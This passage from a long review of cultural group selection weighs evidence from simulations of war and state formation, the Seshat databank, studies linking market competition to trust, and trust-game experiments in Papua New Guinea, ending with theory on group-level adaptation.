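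These experiments are good evidence against a general urge to enforce whatever the group does, but weaker evidence about how a Turkana community deals with a deserter. Raihani and Bshary point out that players in a laboratory have no particular reason to think they belong to the same group. Punishment is also safer in a laboratory than in a village. According to the review *Punishment*, most studies that link the option to punish with more cooperation do not let offenders retaliate. It also cites an analysis of 18 societies, which found that punishment increased cooperation more in wealthy, trusting societies than in poorer, less trusting ones.

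Smith cites a survey of 60 cultures that found much the same moral values everywhere, including helping kin, returning favours and bravery. If punishment can sustain any norm, one might expect more variety. But Smith concedes that groups with worse norms may already have lost out to others. In that case both theories predict the uniformity, and the survey is not evidence for one over the other.

The evidence on how norms change favours self-interested design, at least as an explanation of where rules come from. In California, water users devised rules for managing groundwater without competing with another group. Neighbouring districts later borrowed and adapted the rules, which could count as cultural group selection. Smith adds that related peoples are not much alike in how they share food, and that cooperation among foragers can change within a generation. Conquest is too slow to explain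 such changes, and Smith doubts that imitation between groups explains them either.

### Is culture inherited?

In 2025 Baumard and André questioned whether culture is a system of inheritance at all, whereas most participants in this dispute assume that people acquire at least some norms from one another. Baumard and André's article, *The ecological approach to culture*, appeared in the journal Evolution and Human Behavior and drew a series of commentaries. It describes culture as the lasting changes that people make to their surroundings while pursuing their own interests. An elephant may find a trail left by earlier elephants useful and follow it without inheriting a habit of walking there. In the same way, people respond to the tools, buildings and institutions that earlier generations left. The local conditions that matter on this view include what other people have made as well as the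 climate and the food supply.

In *Using inclusive fitness and eco-evolutionary theory to model cultural evolution*, Iritani and West welcomed the proposal. Biologists already have mathematical models of organisms that alter their own environment, and they thought these models could replace several conflicting approaches to culture. They called applying the framework to specific behaviours, such as cooperation, a crucial next step. *Ecology and the production of cultural materials* (2025) also supports the approach, and uses violence between groups to illustrate how it can generate more precise hypotheses about people's motives.

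Claudio Tennie objected in the commentary *Ecological frameworks should not deny the importance of transmission* (2025). Garfield (2025), in *Legacy and constraint in the evolution of human culture*, found the framework compelling but thought it exaggerated people's freedom to ignore what others had left them. In many herding communities, elders control access to marriage partners, and those who defy the rules may lose the chance to have children. Young people therefore conform even if they disagree, and the resulting stability resembles inheritance. Garfield also argued that leaders in egalitarian societies deliberately teach young people rituals, kinship rules and moral values whose purpose is hard to work out unaided.

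A group can remain distinct if each generation of elders enforces the same marriage rules, even if young people merely put up with those rules. Cultural group selection can then operate whether or not this persistence is called inheritance. If enforcement stops, however, a rule that people obeyed only out of fear should disappear quickly, while one they had learned to believe in should last longer.

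Cultural transmission and local conditions can also have conflicting effects on the same people. Smith gives the example of the Mukogodo of Kenya, who are poorer than their neighbours, so their sons are at a disadvantage in finding wives. Mukogodo parents say they prefer sons, a norm they probably borrowed from those higher-status neighbours, but they invest more in their daughters. A researcher who surveyed only their norms would wrongly conclude that they invest more in sons.

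## Tests on states and firms, 2013–2022

States and firms leave better records than clans and raiding parties, so researchers can compare large numbers of them. If groups that face more competition also cooperate more, there are three possible explanations. People may cooperate more when a rival threatens them. Competition may select among norms that groups already have, because groups with worse norms fail or copy better ones. Or competition in the distant past may have shaped human psychology. Only selection among existing norms is cultural group selection happening today, and it is the hardest of the three to observe.

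### War and the spread of large states

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates three thousand years of war across Africa and Eurasia. It divides the land into squares 100 kilometres on a side. Every square with farming begins as an independent community, which may have some "ultrasocial" traits. These are norms and institutions that hold very large societies together, such as a professional bureaucracy or a willingness to trust people of other ethnic groups. Such traits burden a community, so it is much more likely to lose one than to gain one. Without war, if loss were twenty times as likely as gain, about 5% of communities would have a given trait.

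In the model, war counteracts this loss. Each year, communities on a border may attack their neighbours. The attacking state's power is

*P* = 1 + *βUS*

where *S* is the number of communities in the state, *U* is the average number of ultrasocial traits they have, and *β* sets how much these traits add to power. The defender's power follows the same formula, with a bonus for mountains. A weaker attacker always fails. A stronger one succeeds with a probability equal to the difference between the two powers divided by their sum, so an attacker with three times the defender's power wins half the time. The winner annexes the square, which may then copy the winner's whole set of traits, including any gaps in it. States also break up at random, more often if they are large and less often if they have many ultrasocial traits.

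Military technology affects how often a conquered square takes on its conqueror's traits. Chariots, cavalry and similar innovations start at the edge of the Eurasian steppe, the grassland where nomads rode horses, and spread outwards. Selection for ultrasocial traits therefore becomes strong first near the steppe and later in distant regions.

Turchin and colleagues then used historical atlases to map every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres, century by century, from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They counted how often a large state controlled each of 2,647 farming squares in each of three eras. The table shows how much of the variation in these counts the model explains, both in full and with parts switched off.

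| Version of the model | 1500–500 BCE | 500 BCE–500 CE | 500–1500 CE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 56% | 65% | 47% | 65% |
| Mountains have no effect | 31% | 46% | 35% | 48% |
| Military technology has no effect | 8% | 8% | 2% | 16% |
| Technology starts in random places | 3% | 11% | 0% | 17% |

The full model has 12 adjustable parameters, only four of which matter much. It explains 65% of the variation with parameter values that fit well, and still explains about half across a broad range of values. This is good evidence that large states spread outwards from the steppe. Currie, Turchin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (2020), using a statistical analysis that did not depend on the simulation.

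The evidence about institutions is much weaker, because the maps show territory, not bureaucracies or trust. No version in the table allows for horses helping a ruler conquer and hold land without a change in norms. New traits also arise by chance in the model, whereas a real ruler who feared cavalry could reform the government on purpose, and the resulting map might look much the same. The simulation therefore shows only that selection among institutions could have produced the historical pattern.

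### Seventeen explanations compared

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared war with rival explanations for why societies became more complex. It used Seshat, a databank of past societies that historians and archaeologists help to compile, with data on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The researchers measured complexity by a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. They measured specialisation by counting features such as professional soldiers, courts and examinations for officials.

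The 17 possible causes included the productivity of farming, irrigation, trade, money, class divisions, human sacrifice and moralizing gods. War was hard to measure directly because the historical record contains too little information about its severity. Turchin and colleagues instead scored the variety of weapons, armour and fortifications that each society used, assuming that people invest in these when neighbours threaten them. They added a separate measure for the arrival of iron and cavalry.

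To find out which changes came first, they predicted each society's complexity from its complexity in earlier centuries and from the possible causes a century before. They also allowed for influence from nearby societies and from those with related languages. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of causes and chose those that fit best, with a penalty for each additional cause.

Iron and cavalry were the strongest predictor of all three measures. Overall military technology, the productivity of farming and the time since farming began also appeared in every best model, though not every effect was statistically clear. When Turchin and colleagues replaced the military measures with trade, public works and other services a state might provide, the models fit the data far worse. The best models explained about 90% of the variation, but mostly because large societies tend to remain large.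 Without the terms for past complexity, they explained 58% to 71%.

For a region with four thousand years of farming and yields of one tonne per hectare, their equation for size predicts that societies will settle at about 50,000 people. If iron and cavalry arrive, the predicted size roughly doubles in the first century, passes 400,000 after four centuries and eventually settles at about 1.2 million. These figures are approximate because they use the paper's rounded coefficients. In the major regions of Eurasia, empires of about three million square kilometres did arise three or four centuries after cavalry arrived.

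Stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, that large states caused the cavalry revolution. But horses also carry officials, messages and grain, which makes a large territory easier to govern even in peacetime. Turchin and colleagues' own examples from the Americas suggest that transport mattered. The Aztecs moved troops and supplies on foot and controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres, while the Incas, who built a far larger empire, had llamas. Weapons can also decide a war without better institutions. In Hawaii, for example, King Kamehameha I united the islands soon after Western arms became available.

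The analysis is reasonable evidence that military competition made societies larger and more complex. With one observation per century, it cannot show whether this happened because better-organised states survived or because threatened states deliberately reformed. It also provides little evidence about inherited psychology, because the horse and iron revolutions came long after the tribal instincts are supposed to have evolved.

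### When the record is silent

Another difficulty with Seshat is how to treat a feature that no surviving source mentions. Researchers disputed this in the case of moralizing gods, who punish people for wronging one another. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, belief in such gods helped strangers cooperate, and groups that held it expanded. If so, the belief should have appeared before societies became very large. In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it appeared only afterwards, in societies of around a million people. Their study covered 414 societies in 30 regions, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*.

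Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 490 of the 801 observations on moralizing gods in Whitehouse and colleagues' study, or 61%, were unknown. Whitehouse and colleagues had counted all of these as evidence that people did not believe in such gods, without saying so in their article. Most of the unknown cases were smaller societies, many of which had no writing. In Hawaii, the databank dated moralizing gods to the arrival of Europeans who could write about them, although Polynesian ethnography suggests that the belief was older. Only one of the 12 regions in the main test had a recorded absence of moralizing gods before the first recorded belief in them.

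When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown cases, they estimated that moralizing gods had appeared roughly a thousand years before the first record of them, in much smaller societies. Moving each first appearance back by just one century was enough to reverse the original result. The databank also showed three regions growing from a few thousand people to about 20 million within a century, because it assigned them the population of the empire that had conquered them. In the six regions where neither conquerors nor missionaries had brought the gods, Beheim and colleagues found that complexity rose steadily, with no sharp jump before the gods appeared.

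Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the article but stood by its conclusion. One of them replied in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the critics had mishandled cases in which the gods spread from societies that were already complex. The corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports that fixing the treatment of missing data did not significantly change the main findings. *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) concluded that war, supported by plentiful resources, had promoted both large societies and moralizing religion, and that neither directly caused the other.

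The critics were right about the coding, since a lack of writings is little evidence of what a society believed. Their own estimate is also uncertain, because they fitted their model only to the known cases, which include hardly any absences. It seems best to treat the order of events as unresolved.

The same problem could affect the 2022 analysis of social complexity, which counts a weapon as absent if there is no evidence that a society used it. Large literate states leave more evidence of every kind, which may be part of the reason they seem better armed than small societies. The problem is probably less serious here because metal weapons and walls survive better than beliefs do, the measure combines 46 items, and the data on iron and cavalry come from other maps. Still, independent data would help. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical approaches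 to history, found eight quantitative studies of the evolution of social complexity, six of which used Seshat.

### Competition between firms and trust

Firms fail much faster than New Guinea clans, and economists can observe what happens when competition between firms changes. The economists Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele published a working paper, *Competition Builds Trust*, in 2011 and a fuller study in 2018. They reasoned that employees of a firm in a competitive industry have to work together or risk the firm's survival, and that cooperating at work may lead people to trust others more. They measured trust with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted.

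*The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, a draft of the 2018 study by Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, reports its simplest comparison for 614 American workers surveyed in 2004. Francois and colleagues measured competition in each worker's industry by the share of sales that did not go to the 50 largest firms. Where this share was 10 percentage points higher, workers were about 1.9 points more likely to express trust, after adjustment for income, education and other characteristics. But trusting people might choose competitive industries, so this is weak evidence that competition creates trust.

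Francois and colleagues sought better evidence in changes to American banking rules. Starting in the 1970s, states let in banks from other states, each at a different time. This made credit easier to get, and many more firms opened and closed. Trust had not been rising before the reforms, but it began to rise about four years after them. The preferred estimate is a gain of 1.6 percentage points per year relative to the state's existing trend. That would add up to 16 points in a decade, a very large effect for a change in banking rules. Easier credit could also have increased trust in other ways, such as by creating better jobs, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from state averages whether the effect came through the workplace.

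They therefore followed 6,447 German workers through surveys in 2003, 2008 and 2013. About a quarter of the observations involved a change of industry. They measured competition as 1 minus the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of firms' squared market shares, so a monopoly scores 0. Workers who moved to an industry that scored 0.1 higher became about 4.5 percentage points more likely to trust people, and those who moved the other way became less likely to. (The draft's text gives a slope a tenth as large, but only the larger figure, from its graph, fits the reported standard error.) Trust hardly changed on average among workers who stayed in the same industry. Workers who moved to more competitive industries did not earn more, and workers whose trust had already risen were no more likely to make such a move.

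These results resemble those for the Hadza, who adjusted their contributions when they changed camps. They support the idea that newcomers learn from the people around them, which cultural group selection requires. The results do not show selection among firms, which would require measuring norms inside each firm and checking whether firms with more cooperative norms survived, grew or attracted imitators. More firms closed after the banking reforms, but nobody knows whether the ones that closed were less cooperative.

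### Rival pairs in the laboratory

Francois and colleagues also ran an experiment in Paris. In each of 19 rounds, players were paired with a new anonymous partner, received 10 euros each, and decided how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 and split it equally, so a player got back only 75 cents of each euro contributed. In the competitive version, they also matched each pair with a rival pair and paid out a pair's fund only if it had contributed at least as much as its rival.

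Without competition, the median contribution started at about 2 euros and fell below 1. With competition, it started just under 5, soon rose above 6 and stayed there until the final round. Afterwards, 67% of players in the competitive version said people can be trusted, compared with 51% in the version without competition.

Random assignment makes this the clearest evidence that competition itself changes behaviour. But the rule also changes players' incentives. If everyone else contributes all 10 euros, a player who does the same gets 15, while one who contributes 9 makes the pair lose and is left with 1, so contributing is not a sacrifice. The experiment also involved no selection between groups, because no pair died out, expanded or copied another.

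Players seem to have become more trusting because they learned that people in general were more cooperative than they had thought. Those who happened to meet generous people later reported more trust, and the effect was the same whether those people were partners or rivals. Gratitude cannot explain this, because generous rivals made it harder to get paid. According to the published paper, quoted in the blog post *Does Competition Increases Trust?* (2022), permanent effects from such brief exposure seem implausible, but years in a competitive workplace could have them.

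### People who have lived through war

War is closer than market competition to the conflicts in most models of cultural group selection. In *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases* (2014), Michal Bauer, Alessandra Cassar, Julie Chytilová and Joseph Henrich compared people whom war had affected to different degrees. They studied children in Georgia after the 2008 war and adults in Sierra Leone after its civil war. Participants chose how to divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous person from inside or outside their own group.

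People who had experienced more of the war chose equal divisions more often when the other person belonged to their own group, but not when the other person was an outsider. The effect was concentrated among people who had lived through the war between the ages of about 7 and 20. Younger children showed no measurable effect, and older adults showed only a weak one. The comparison depends on the violence not having fallen mainly on people who were already more egalitarian. That is easier to believe of children, who have little say in where they live.

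The study supports the claim that conflict changes how individuals treat their own group, and suggests that the change can last for years. It does not test selection among norms, because it tracks individuals rather than the success of their groups. The age pattern might be expected if past wars had favoured a readiness to side with one's group under threat, but children and teenagers may simply learn more readily from any experience. Comparing survivors of wars with survivors of earthquakes would help separate these explanations, since an earthquake also forces people to depend on their neighbours but involves no rival group.

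## Group competition combined with repeated interaction, 2024

People cooperate with strangers they will probably never meet again, even when no rival group is present. Delton and Krasnow (2014) explain this by repeated interaction. In their example, a man one meets at an airport may never reappear, but treating him badly would be a serious mistake if he did. Suppose losing a future partner would be 20 times as harmful to oneself as the effort of helping him. Helping is then the better choice whenever the chance of meeting again is above 5%. In the small bands that the mismatch hypothesis assumes, selection may therefore have favoured people who treat every acquaintance, especially one from their own group, as the start of a long relationship.

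Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, doubt this. Someone could avoid the mistake by holding back at first and cooperating only if the other person turned up again. In experiments, people also distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and those that are not.

Competition between groups is the main alternative to repeated interaction as an explanation for human cooperation. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) examined the two explanations separately and together, using the same game in simulations and in an experiment in Papua New Guinea.

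### The game and the three scenarios

Two players each have an endowment of 1. The first mover can transfer any part of it to the second mover, who receives double the amount. The second mover can then transfer any part of her own endowment back, which is also doubled. If both transfer everything, each ends up with 2, and if neither transfers anything, each keeps 1. If they play only once, the second mover does best by returning nothing, and a first mover who foresees this sends nothing.

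A strategy in the simulations consists of an opening transfer and a rule for replying to the partner's latest transfer. The population has 40 groups of 24 people, and either 8 or 16 members of each group move to another group every generation. Efferson and colleagues compared three scenarios:

- **Repetition alone:** people play only with members of their own group, usually 100 times with the same partner, and groups do not compete.
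- **Group competition alone:** each person plays once with a member of their own group and once with a member of a neighbouring group, and can treat the two differently. The two groups then sometimes compete, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser.
- **Both together:** the same as group competition alone, except that people play 100 times with the partner from their own group.

A contest between groups can represent a war, a struggle over a resource or the displacement of one culture by another. Since nobody knows how often ancestral people changed groups or whom they fought, Efferson and colleagues varied these and other conditions. They simulated 50 populations for each of 936 combinations of conditions.

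### Why repetition fails alone

Most models of reciprocity include players who escalate, returning more than they received until both partners give everything, and players who de-escalate, returning less until neither gives anything. Efferson and colleagues also allowed ambiguous reciprocity, in which players respond to low transfers with higher ones and to high transfers with lower ones.

A simplified version of the game shows why this matters. Suppose partners play for so long that their opening transfers no longer affect the result. A strict escalator replies to a transfer of 0 with 0.4 and a lenient one with 0.6, and both reply to a full transfer with a full transfer. An ambiguous player replies to 0 with 0.3 and to a full transfer with 0.7. A de-escalator replies to 0 with 0 and to a full transfer with 0.4. Between these extremes, replies rise linearly with the transfer. The table gives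 what each player eventually earns per game.

| Player | Against a strict escalator | Against a lenient escalator | Against an ambiguous player | Against a de-escalator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict escalator | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
| Lenient escalator | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| Ambiguous player | 1.92 | 2.07 | 1.50 | 0.93 |
| De-escalator | 1.84 | 2.14 | 1.57 | 1.00 |

Someone who sends 0.1 less to a lenient escalator gets a reply that is 0.04 lower. Transfers are doubled, so she loses 0.08 but keeps the 0.1, a net gain of 0.02. A strict escalator lowers her reply by 0.06, so the sender loses 0.12 and ends up 0.02 worse off. In this version of the game, an escalator is safe from partners who give slightly less if she replies to a transfer of 0 with less than half her endowment.

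But strict and lenient escalators earn the same when they play one another, so selection does not keep a cooperative population strict. Chance eventually makes the population too lenient, and ambiguous players can then invade. They arise easily, because an escalator who replies to a full transfer with slightly less than everything is already ambiguous. De-escalators would do even better, but an escalator has to change her replies to both low and high transfers to become one. Once ambiguous players are common, de-escalators replace them, and everyone ends up with 1.

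The simulated populations went through the same stages. Cooperation lasted only when Efferson and colleagues excluded ambiguous reciprocity. Otherwise it collapsed, even when each pair played 1,000 games, when transfers quadrupled in value, or when players made mistakes. In the University of Zurich's *Combination of Group Competition and Repeated Interactions Promotes Cooperation*, the economist Ernst Fehr, one of the researchers, called this "perhaps the most provocative result" of the study.

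Efferson and colleagues argue convincingly that there is no biological reason to exclude ambiguous reciprocity, which requires a player to remember only one transfer. Evidence that this strategy ever undermined cooperation among real people is harder to find. Ambiguous players are common only briefly in the simulations, so the theory predicts that few exist today.

### Why group competition usually fails alone

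Without repetition, migration and selection within groups usually outweighed competition between groups. Cooperation evolved only under three conditions together:

- Only 8 of the 24 members of each group moved every generation.
- The outcome of a contest depended as strongly on the groups' resources as the simulations allowed.
- People moved before they played, not between the game and the contest.

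The timing of migration matters because people who move after playing take their gains with them, so a cooperative group loses part of what its members produced just before it needs those resources to win.

Winning can also bring less benefit than it seems to. If a cooperative group defeats its neighbour and settles an offshoot on the land, its next opponent may be that offshoot, which is just as cooperative. This is the group-level version of the competition between relatives that cancelled the benefit of helping in Lehmann and colleagues' model. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, calculated how much difference it makes. In their model, groups of *n* people live in a ring. Cooperators reproduce less than others in their group, but groups with more cooperators are more likely to produce a copy of themselves. If the copy can replace any group in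 the ring, and selection is weak, cooperation spreads when

*b*/*c* > (*p*/*q*) × (1 − *r*₀)/(*nr*₀)

where *b* measures the benefit to the group, *c* is the cost to the cooperator, *p*/*q* is how often individuals reproduce relative to groups, and *r*₀ is the relatedness between members of a group. If the copy can replace only an adjacent group, and the ring is large, the *r*₀ in the denominator becomes *r*₀ − *r*₁, where *r*₁ is the relatedness between members of adjacent groups. With *r*₀ = 0.5 and *r*₁ = 0.4, for instance, the benefit would have to be five times as large. Competition between neighbours also tends to increase *r*₀, which helps cooperators, but Akdeniz and van Veelen proved that this never fully compensates when there are more than three groups.

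Their examples suggest that real groups mostly fight nearby groups. The Enga of New Guinea fight other Enga, and Shilluk settlements, which lie in a line along the Nile, feud with their neighbours. The usual test is whether the benefit times F_ST exceeds the cost. This test assumes that every group competes equally with every other, so it can overstate how easily selection favours cooperation. Measuring F_ST only between neighbours, as Bell and colleagues did for countries, should reduce this error, because similar neighbours then produce a low F_ST.

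How much local competition hurts cooperation also depends on which neighbour loses its land. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, simulated a ring of groups in which a cooperative group helps the groups on either side to its own detriment. Cooperation disappeared when a successful group's offshoot replaced one of these neighbours at random, but some survived when the offshoot replaced the neighbour that was doing worse, even with selection against cooperation inside every group. Cancellation may therefore be weaker if groups tend to attack failing neighbours.

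### What the two mechanisms do together

Efferson and colleagues often found that repeated interaction and group competition together produced high cooperation within groups in cases where neither was enough alone. Cooperation could evolve even if everyone was selfish at first, 16 of 24 people changed groups each generation, and groups always faced the same neighbours. They called the result super-additive because cooperation exceeded the sum of what the two mechanisms produced separately. In the main comparisons, the large gains were missing only when 16 people changed groups after the game but before the contest between groups.

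In the simplified game, a group of escalators earns twice as much per person as a group of de-escalators. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but if a group becomes too lenient and its cooperation collapses, it is likely to lose its next contest, and a group that still cooperates can replace it. This competition between groups is a form of equilibrium selection, though without the punishment or conformity that Boyd and Richerson relied on.

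The groups did not have to differ much, as only about 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies lay between them. That is close to the 8% Bell and colleagues found for culture in neighbouring countries, but about ten times the genetic figure Langergraber and colleagues found for hunter-gatherers. The result is therefore easier to apply to strategies that people learn than to inherited instincts. Efferson and colleagues expect cultural transmission would strengthen the effect, but they did not simulate it.

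In these simulations, people evolved low opening transfers and de-escalating replies towards outsiders. Each person plays one game with an outsider and 100 inside the group, so the game with the outsider hardly affects their success. Selection still lowers opening transfers to outsiders, but outsiders so rarely send large amounts that replies to large transfers drift to a middling level. The reciprocity towards outsiders is therefore partly a product of weak selection rather than a strategy for dealing with rivals.

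### The Perepka and the Ngenika

Helen Bernhard ran the experiment with the Perepka and the Ngenika, two farming peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. She had lived in the area for 15 years and spoke Tok Pisin, the local language. The two peoples lived about 30 kilometres apart and knew of each other, but nobody remembered any hostilities between them.

Each player received five kina, about half of a good day's wage for casual labour, and learned only which group their partner belonged to. Of the 73 first movers, 36 had a partner from their own group and 37 had one from the other group. The 70 second movers (36 with a partner from their own group and 34 with one from the other) stated how much they would return for each possible transfer from zero to five kina before learning what the first mover had sent. Bernhard doubled the transfers in both directions.

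First movers sent much more to members of their own group than to outsiders. The odds of sending more than any given amount were about six times as high with an insider. Second movers returned more when they received more, whoever the partner was, but on average they escalated with insiders and de-escalated with outsiders. The one exception was that a few second movers returned something to an outsider who had sent nothing.

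| | With one's own group | With the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition alone | Low transfers, de-escalating | Low transfers, de-escalating |
| Group competition alone, under most conditions | Low transfers, de-escalating | Low transfers, de-escalating |
| Group competition alone, under the three narrow conditions | High transfers, escalating | Low transfers, de-escalating |
| Both, where they reinforce each other | High transfers, escalating | Low transfers, de-escalating |
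| Perepka and Ngenika | High transfers, escalating | Low transfers, de-escalating |

Efferson and colleagues conclude that only the combination reliably predicts this behaviour. Group competition alone also predicts it, but only under the narrow conditions, and repetition alone would predict escalation with insiders if ambiguous reciprocity were impossible. The experiment therefore cannot rule out either mechanism without the simulations, which depend on guesses about how ancestral people lived.

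Efferson and colleagues chose the Western Highlands because states have relatively little influence on social life there, as was true for most of human evolution. But the participants had grown up with local norms about whom to trust. Such norms can teach people to treat insiders and outsiders differently without any special instinct, as they may among the Turkana. The groups also match the simulations imperfectly, because the simulated outsider comes from a group that one's own may soon have to fight, while the Perepka and the Ngenika had no such rivalry.

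However many people took part, the experiment compares only one pair of groups. It shows that the predicted behaviour exists, but not that it is widespread or ancient. Efferson and colleagues cite evidence from 42 nations that people favour their compatriots, but this does not show whether they escalate with insiders and de-escalate with outsiders. Playing the same game with many pairs of groups, some friendly and some hostile, would be more informative. An evolved psychology should produce similar results in most of them, while learned norms should produce results that follow each pair's history. (A later version of the experiment used language models as players, which cannot help with this question.)

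Commitment could also explain why second movers return money. According to Akdeniz and van Veelen's 2021 article, someone whose conscience obliges her to repay trust may do better than a selfish person, because others who recognise this will trust her with more money. This explanation requires neither repeated games nor competition between groups. The players in Papua New Guinea could not judge a partner's character, but they might have assumed that members of their own group felt more obliged to repay them.

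### Is repetition really so weak?

No formal reply to Efferson and colleagues seems to have appeared, but two later studies of repeated games reach more favourable conclusions about repetition. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, modelled networks in which each player interacts only with certain others. In one network, cooperation in a single game requires a benefit of 10 times the cost. According to their formulas, an endless game lowers this requirement to 3.4 times if players respond only to their partner's last move, and to 1.9 times if they also respond to their own. However, for players who respond only to the partner, any chance of error removes the advantage of repetition.

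In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) found that repetition could produce almost full cooperation even when helpers lost 99.7% as much as recipients gained. This required frequent mutation and a population of at least 1,000. In populations of 100, cooperation often failed because reciprocators drifted towards being too lenient, much as the escalators did in Efferson and colleagues' simulations. In larger populations, mutation maintained a mixture of strategies that slowed this drift.

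Nowak's result weakens any general claim that repetition cannot sustain cooperation, but it does not directly contradict the simulations. Nowak's players can cooperate with any probability, but in each round they either cooperate or defect, so they cannot send a partner slightly less than they received. New strategies in the model also tend towards extremes, and cooperation falls sharply without this bias. Running Efferson and colleagues' game with Nowak's population sizes and mutation rates would show whether ambiguous reciprocity still destroys cooperation when chance has less influence.

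## Whether societies become collective agents, 1998–2026

People have compared societies to living bodies since at least Plato, and cultural group selection seems to give the comparison a scientific basis. If groups competed and the winners' norms spread, a society might have traits, adaptations or even goals of its own. But these are three separate claims, and one can be true while the next is false, as in the case of an army.

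If a thousand brave men gather to defend a valley with no officers and no plan, every member cooperates, but the army has no trait beyond the sum of its members' courage. If instead some carry bows, some carry shields, some look after the food, and officers direct them all, they can besiege a town together, which none of them could do alone. The army then has an organized trait. A group-level adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped earlier groups compete. The army's organization may not be one, because a general could have devised it recently.

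In another valley, the same arrangement may be centuries old and have become common because armies without it lost, which would make it a group-level adaptation. But the army might still consist of clans that turn up, take their customary places in the line and go home, with nobody able to decide for all of them whom to fight or when to make peace. To be a collective agent, the army would have to hold goals and beliefs and act on them as a unit.

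### A crude superorganism

Most models of cultural group selection describe a group by the share of its members who cooperate. Paul Smaldino, who models social behaviour, objected to this in *The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits* (2014). He was interested in traits that depend on members coordinating different tasks, as the harpooner and helmsman do in Beheim and Bell's whaling crew. Competition between groups can act on such traits even if the members of rival groups are equally brave and generous.

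An organization is harder to pass on than a norm, because a newcomer can learn a norm from almost anybody. Suppose a group of 100 people depends on five specialists, and half its members, chosen at random, leave to found a new group. The chance that all five specialists are among them is about 3%. Otherwise, the new group will resemble the old one only if its members know enough to train replacements, or if someone has written down how things work.

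Insect colonies solve this problem by growing each kind of worker afresh. Biologists treat the most integrated colonies as something like single animals and call them superorganisms. In the subtitle of *Complex Societies*, Richerson and Boyd called human society "a crude superorganism". They thought the societies of the past few thousand years rivalled those of social insects in complexity. But people still have their own children and favour their relatives and friends, and their tribal social instincts often conflict with the institutions of a large state.

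The ranked lineages of Polynesia, described by the archaeologist Patrick Kirch, are an example of such a compromise. A chief was normally the eldest son of the previous chief, and other people's rank depended on how closely they were related to the senior line. Islanders thus used ordinary family loyalty to fill political offices. On small islands the chief still grew his own food. On Hawaii, where chiefdoms grew to tens of thousands of people, the nobles dropped commoners from the ranking. The system was an organized trait of the whole society, but one class gained most from it.

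*The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* agrees that no humans are superorganisms in the way insects are. It proposes the term "economic superorganism" for any species that farms, including humans and some insects, because farming joins its members in a highly integrated system of production. The term fairly describes how people in farming societies depend on one another, but dependence alone does not make a society adapted.

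### When groups have adaptations

In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) worked out mathematically when a group can have adaptations of its own. Biologists often treat an animal as if it were trying to maximize its inclusive fitness, and Grafen had shown that this correctly predicts how natural selection changes gene frequencies. He and Gardner tried the same approach with groups, treating each one as an imaginary agent that chooses among all the forms a group might take to leave as many offspring as possible. A group is "optimal" if no other form would leave more. They then looked for six links between this picture and the Price equation.

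| Link | Clonal groups | Competition within groups fully suppressed | All other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all groups are optimal, no gene changes in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If all groups are optimal, no rare new gene can spread | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If all groups fall equally short, no gene changes in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If all groups fall equally short, some rare new gene would spread | Holds | Fails | Fails |
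| If groups differ, each gene changes by its covariance with group fitness | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If no gene is changing and no new gene could spread, all groups are optimal | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The worked example for the Price equation shows how the links fail in ordinary groups. A group does best if everyone cooperates, which gives each member a fitness of 12. If all groups were like this, none could do better, so if the links held, no new gene should be able to spread. But a free-rider born into a large group of cooperators has a fitness of almost 13, so free-riding spreads and the groups do worse. Selection between groups can be strong, and can even outweigh selection within them for a while, without making groups behave like maximizers.

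Members of a clonal group all carry the same genes, so selection cannot act within the group. Where competition within a group is fully suppressed, members may differ genetically, but all can expect the same number of offspring, so a gene can do better only if its whole group does. Two links still fail in this second case, because a better kind of group may require several rare genes to come together in one place, and they may not.

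Human groups meet neither condition. Langergraber and colleagues found an average F_ST of 0.005 between hunter-gatherer groups, whereas it would be 1 between genetically different clonal groups. (A staff made up of copies of one AI model would come closer to a clonal group.) People in the same group also differ in how many children they can expect. In Bowles's model, food sharing and monogamy reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

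Most insect societies fail the strict test too. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extended the proof to colonies with one queen and sterile workers. All six links hold even if the workers are only distantly related to the queen. But all six fail if workers can lay eggs or the colony has a second queen, and biologists have found a single queen completely monopolizing reproduction only in some ants and stingless bees. Gardner and Grafen accept that no real species satisfies their conditions perfectly, and they recommend thinking in terms of group adaptation wherever selection within groups has a negligible effect. This is the case in honeybees, whose workers stop one another from reproducing, but selection within groups has a far from negligible effect on human genes.

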